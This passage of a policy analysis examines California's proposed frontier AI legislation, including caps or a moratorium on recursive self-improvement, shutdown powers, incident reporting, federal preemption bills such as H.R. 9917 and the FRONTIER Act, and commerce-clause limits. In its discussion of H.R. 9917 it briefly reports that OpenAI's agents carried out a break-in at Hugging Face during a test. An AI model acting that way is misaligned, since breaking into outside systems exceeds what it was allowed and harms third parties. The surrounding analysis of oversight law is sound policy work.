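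| Route | Votes needed in each house | Earliest likely start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | Majority | 1 January 2028 |
| Budget-related bill | Majority | On signature, probably in late June or July 2027 |
| Special session | Majority | The 91st day after the session ends: 28 May 2027 if it ended on 26 February |
| Bill with an urgency clause | Two-thirds | On signature, perhaps in March or April 2027 |

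An urgency clause, which states why a law must take effect immediately, needs 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. Democrats held more seats than that in both houses during the session that just ended, but they would have few votes to spare if moderates objected to a shutdown power or an RSI cap. Legislators could require faster incident reports in a bill with an urgency clause and leave the more disputed powers for an ordinary bill.

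Moses also mentions executive orders and emergency powers. A governor can use an order to make state agencies act faster, as Newsom did in September, but generally needs a statute to impose new duties on private companies. Declaring an emergency would temporarily give Becerra wider powers, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent system of audits, and a developer would probably sue almost immediately.

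If a bill were signed, some duties could take effect sooner than others. Legislators could write a 48-hour reporting deadline into the statute and make it binding as soon as the law took effect. State safety standards would take longer if GovOps had to write them as regulations. California agencies normally publish a draft, take public comments for at least 45 days, respond to them, and send the result to another state office for review. If GovOps published draft standards in March 2028, they might take effect that October, almost two years after the report. Kokotajlo gave fully automated AI research an even chance of arriving by about the end of 2028. A bill could allow emergency regulations, which take effect within weeks but expire after about six months unless the agency renews them or completes the normal process.

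Opponents could still try to stop an ordinary bill by referendum after the governor signed it. They would have 90 days to collect signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, probably more than half a million. If they succeeded, the law would be suspended until voters decided on it. For a bill signed in October 2027, that vote would be in November 2028.

Restaurant companies used the referendum process to keep a 2022 law on fast-food wages from taking effect, and legislators replaced it with a compromise a year later. AI developers could easily afford a similar campaign. An urgency clause, which requires two-thirds support in the legislature, would exempt the proposals from a referendum and let them take effect sooner.

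### The first bills

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a bill from Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta, would limit the share of computing that labs may use for RSI and require independently verified monthly safety reports, according to Focal News. GovOps reportedly asked only for quarterly figures on automated research and a cap that the state could impose later. The bill is therefore stricter than the GovOps report on reporting and limits, though it would cover only five labs.

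The separate package introduced the same day would go even further. It includes the safety standards and shutdown plans that GovOps wants, and KTVU reported that it also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and stronger human oversight of AI systems.

Under a 10 percent cap, the lab with 200,000 chips in the earlier example could keep using 20,000 of them for automated research, while a moratorium would require it to stop that research. Whether engineers could still use AI agents to write training code under a moratorium would depend on the definition of "self-improving." Legislators will probably have to choose one policy or combine them, for instance by starting with a cap and pausing the research only if a verifier finds a serious danger.

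RSI is therefore the most prominent subject of the first bills, but Becerra does not list it among his priorities. Although he has not opposed a cap, supporters of the other proposals have a practical reason to keep them in separate bills, because a dispute over RSI could otherwise delay incident reporting or verification.

### Supporters and likely opponents

Safety advocates have welcomed the report. Jay Shooster of the advocacy group Citizen Safe AI said Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if the recommendations became law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the report "excellent" but warned that much of the incident-reporting proposal would depend on how legislators worded it. AVERI backed the research-spending test. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, expected "debates about the power of the states and the power of the federal government".

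The outside advisers have defended their work too. Rob Reich said there was "more oversight of the cafeteria offering sandwiches to employees" at a frontier developer than of its models, according to Newsroom America. Alondra Nelson accused large technology companies of "a cavalier attitude toward risk". Nick Maduros, who heads GovOps, called safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin".

The Governor's office selected these reactions, all favorable, so they are a poor guide to the opposition a bill would meet. In one, Jason Wolfe, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, said he "personally" supported many of the ideas, which suggests some sympathy inside the labs but does not commit any company.

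AI developers have been more willing to accept disclosure requirements than shutdown requirements. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a transparency law, in 2025, and OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend it to models still in training. Moses nevertheless expects some version of a shutdown power to pass, and thinks labs might well support a carefully written law with targeted safety requirements.

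Business groups may resist more firmly than the labs, because some of their members fear that the next definition of a covered developer will include them. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed even the voluntary version of SB 813 in 2025. Legislators could reduce that opposition by dropping the phrase "all AI developers" and stating in the bill that businesses that only use AI models have no new duties.

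Interest in the legislature goes well beyond the lawmakers who wrote the December bills. Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that lawmakers questioned AI executives and experts at an October hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards. Legislators who want the state to act could still disagree about who pays the verifier.

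### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress can pass a statute that expressly bars states from regulating a subject. Courts can also infer preemption, for example when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law would frustrate Congress's goals.

A president's objection alone cannot override a state law. When President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, replied that "only Congress can establish" a framework that preempts state laws. That is generally true, although a federal agency can sometimes preempt state law through regulations that Congress has authorized it to write.

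The Trump administration says it wants Congress to pass such a framework to preempt a patchwork of state laws and reduce companies' compliance costs, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In its AI Action Plan, the administration also threatened action against states whose AI rules it considered burdensome, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws, among others.

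Until Congress passes a statute that conflicts with California's law, the task force would have to rely mainly on the Constitution, probably the commerce clause. It cannot win a case just by showing that a state rule is expensive.

### Bills in Congress

The federal bill closest to GovOps's shutdown proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

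Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would cover a system if training it cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices. If an operator offers the system to others, the bill would apply only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Revenue from the operator's other businesses and money from investors would not count.

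Operators would report incidents to the department within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. GovOps has not specified its own penalties, so California's legislators might want to look at the federal figures.

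Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it would probably not have covered the break-in. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. It also covers only systems offered to third parties, and the main model was unreleased. GovOps's proposals are better suited to this kind of incident because they would put verifiers inside the lab during training.

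If Congress passed H.R. 9917 without mentioning state law, California could probably still create its own shutdown power, because a company can obey two shutdown orders at once. But a company might argue that Congress had given the decision to national security officials and that a state order would interfere with their judgment. A clause expressly preserving state powers would settle the question.

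The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a much greater threat to California's plans. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill as introduced would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on outside audits, incident reports and the disclosure of risks. GovOps's mandatory verification, 48-hour deadline and quarterly research figures all fall under those subjects. A shutdown order might survive, since it is neither a disclosure nor an audit, but the state would lose much of the information it needs to use one well.

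Trahan has since moved toward California's position. On 19 November she published an outline of a bill that would preempt weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, creating what she called "a federal floor". She had not published the bill's text by the end of November.

For example, if Congress set a national deadline of 72 hours for incident reports and California had adopted GovOps's 48-hour deadline, the bill as introduced would invalidate California's shorter deadline. Trahan's outline would let it stand, but a state that still allowed 15 days would have to follow the federal deadline.

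Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass his bill before the current session ends, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of the month. If it doesn't pass by early January, he will have to introduce it again.

He would do so from a stronger position because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November and will take control of the House in January. He accepts that federal rules could override state ones if Congress sets a reasonable standard, but he would reject a bill that stops states from going further. He is also drafting a bill that would set minimum federal requirements for AI testing, auditing and disclosure.

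The new Congress will probably be less willing to block California. Even the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But Democrats cannot easily pass a strong federal law either, because Trump could veto it and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A deadlock would help California, because its law stands until Congress or a court displaces it. Newsom, however, has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or use it as a minimum.

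### When a federal standard could satisfy state law

The laws of California, New York and Illinois each let a developer meet certain state duties by following an equivalent federal standard. According to Morrison Foerster, a state agency first identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirement, or stricter. The developer then files a declaration that it will follow the federal standard. After that, following the federal standard counts as compliance with the state duty, and violating the federal standard also violates state law.

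All three states let a state agency accept a federal standard for incident reports as equivalent to the state's own, and Illinois also allows this for frameworks and audits. The agency makes that decision, so none of the three states has to accept a federal standard merely because Congress calls it equivalent.

H.R. 9917's 15-day deadline matches the ordinary deadline in SB 53, so Cal OES might consider accepting the federal bill today. Cal OES could still refuse because the bill does not cover unreleased systems. If California adopted a 48-hour deadline, the federal rule would clearly be too weak.

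SB 53's clause would not cover most of GovOps's other proposals, so a new bill would have to extend it. Legislators could borrow Illinois's wording for standards and audits. For containment protocols, they could similarly accept a developer's federal shutdown plan if an independent body had tested it.

Shutdown orders need a different arrangement, because a developer cannot satisfy an order to stop one model by complying with a general federal standard. A bill could require state officials to consult Homeland Security first, if time allows, and to withdraw their order once a federal order has contained the threat.

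Morrison Foerster wrote that these clauses also weaken the case for implied preemption in court, because state officials can ease a conflict with federal law without waiting for new legislation. The clauses would not help against a federal statute that expressly forbids the state rule.

### The commerce clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long held that this power also limits what states can do, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. A state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states. A court can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

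Critics of state AI laws argue that California would in effect regulate the whole country, because a lab usually trains one model for all its customers.

The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld the California pork law described earlier. The producers argued that California was controlling farms in other states, but all nine justices agreed that large practical effects elsewhere are not enough on their own to strike down a law. California had applied the same rule to its own farmers, and producers who objected could stop selling there.

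That reply is strong for a law covering models sold in California, and stronger for one covering labs based there, because the state would be regulating its own companies. The claim that the law would favor in-state companies is weak, because many leading AI companies are Californian and would bear most of the costs.

The producers lost the pork case even though five justices thought they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. They lost partly because one of the five, Justice Barrett, thought judges could not weigh financial costs against a moral interest in how farmers treat pigs. Courts may find AI rules easier to weigh, since the costs of compliance and the harms from a cyberattack can both be measured in dollars or lives. That would help California if it had good evidence of the danger, but a court could at least consider a developer's argument.

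The Court also distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions outside the state by people with no connection to it. Suppose a lab in Seattle trains a model in Ohio and uses it only for its own research. California would have a weak legal case for capping that research, even if an accident could harm Californians. If the lab sold access to the model in Los Angeles, California could reasonably set conditions on the sale, but would have more trouble stopping sales in Texas.

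Legislators could reduce the risk by limiting the law to developers that are based in California, do the regulated work there or offer the model there. They should also ask courts, through a clause in the law, to preserve the rest of it if one application is invalid. Then a successful challenge to the Seattle lab's cap would leave the audits of San Francisco labs in place.

Congress could remove most of the problem by authorizing states to regulate interstate commerce in ways they otherwise could not. Trahan's federal floor might do this, but the Court requires Congress to make such permission unmistakably clear. Merely declining to preempt stricter state laws may not be enough. Developers could still challenge shutdown orders on due process and free speech grounds.

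### What developers can prepare now

Law firms' published advice mostly concerns SB 53 as enacted, so it is a good starting point for work that will be useful whatever happens to the proposals. ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law* advises large frontier developers to draft their public framework and schedule its reviews, keep the information they need for transparency reports, create a process to detect and document critical safety incidents, and post notices of employees' whistleblower rights. The National Law Review recommends first checking whether SB 53 applies.

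The closest model for how companies could respond to the proposals is the advice in Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, which followed the 2025 expert report, when companies also had recommendations but no final law. The firm suggested that companies expect legislation, take part in the policy process and set up internal AI governance early.

The table divides the work on that basis. The right-hand column follows from GovOps's recommendations and could change with the text of a bill.

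| Subject | Useful under existing law | Depends on the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Compare each model's training operations, and the revenue of the developer and its affiliates, with SB 53's thresholds | Calculate frontier research spending and check smaller models for catastrophic capabilities |
| Safety rules | Write, follow and review the framework | Compare it with the state's minimum standards |
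| Incidents | Prepare for California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour one | Arrange weekend cover for a 48-hour deadline and define attempted theft |
| Outside checks | Keep evidence for Illinois's audits from 2028 | Choose or receive a certified verifier and give it full access |
| Shutdown | Test the incident-response plan in the framework | Have a verifier check the containment protocol and an executive certify it |
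| Automated research | Assess catastrophic risk from internal use | Report quarterly figures and prepare for a cap |

Some steps in the right-hand column are still worth taking early because they take little effort and can't be done retroactively. If a lab starts recording in January 2027 whether a person or an agent started each computing job, it will have a year of records by the time an ordinary bill could take effect. If it waits, it may have to guess who or what started earlier jobs. A company can also run a shutdown drill now, which would be wise even if every bill failed.

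Hiring a verifier on a three-year contract would be premature, because GovOps does not have to publish its criteria until May 2027 and the chosen firm might not meet them. A developer could instead arrange a short outside review of its weakest area and use the findings when legislators ask for comments. If a shutdown drill took four hours to stop every copy of a model, that figure would be far more useful at a hearing than a general complaint that the bill's deadline is too short.
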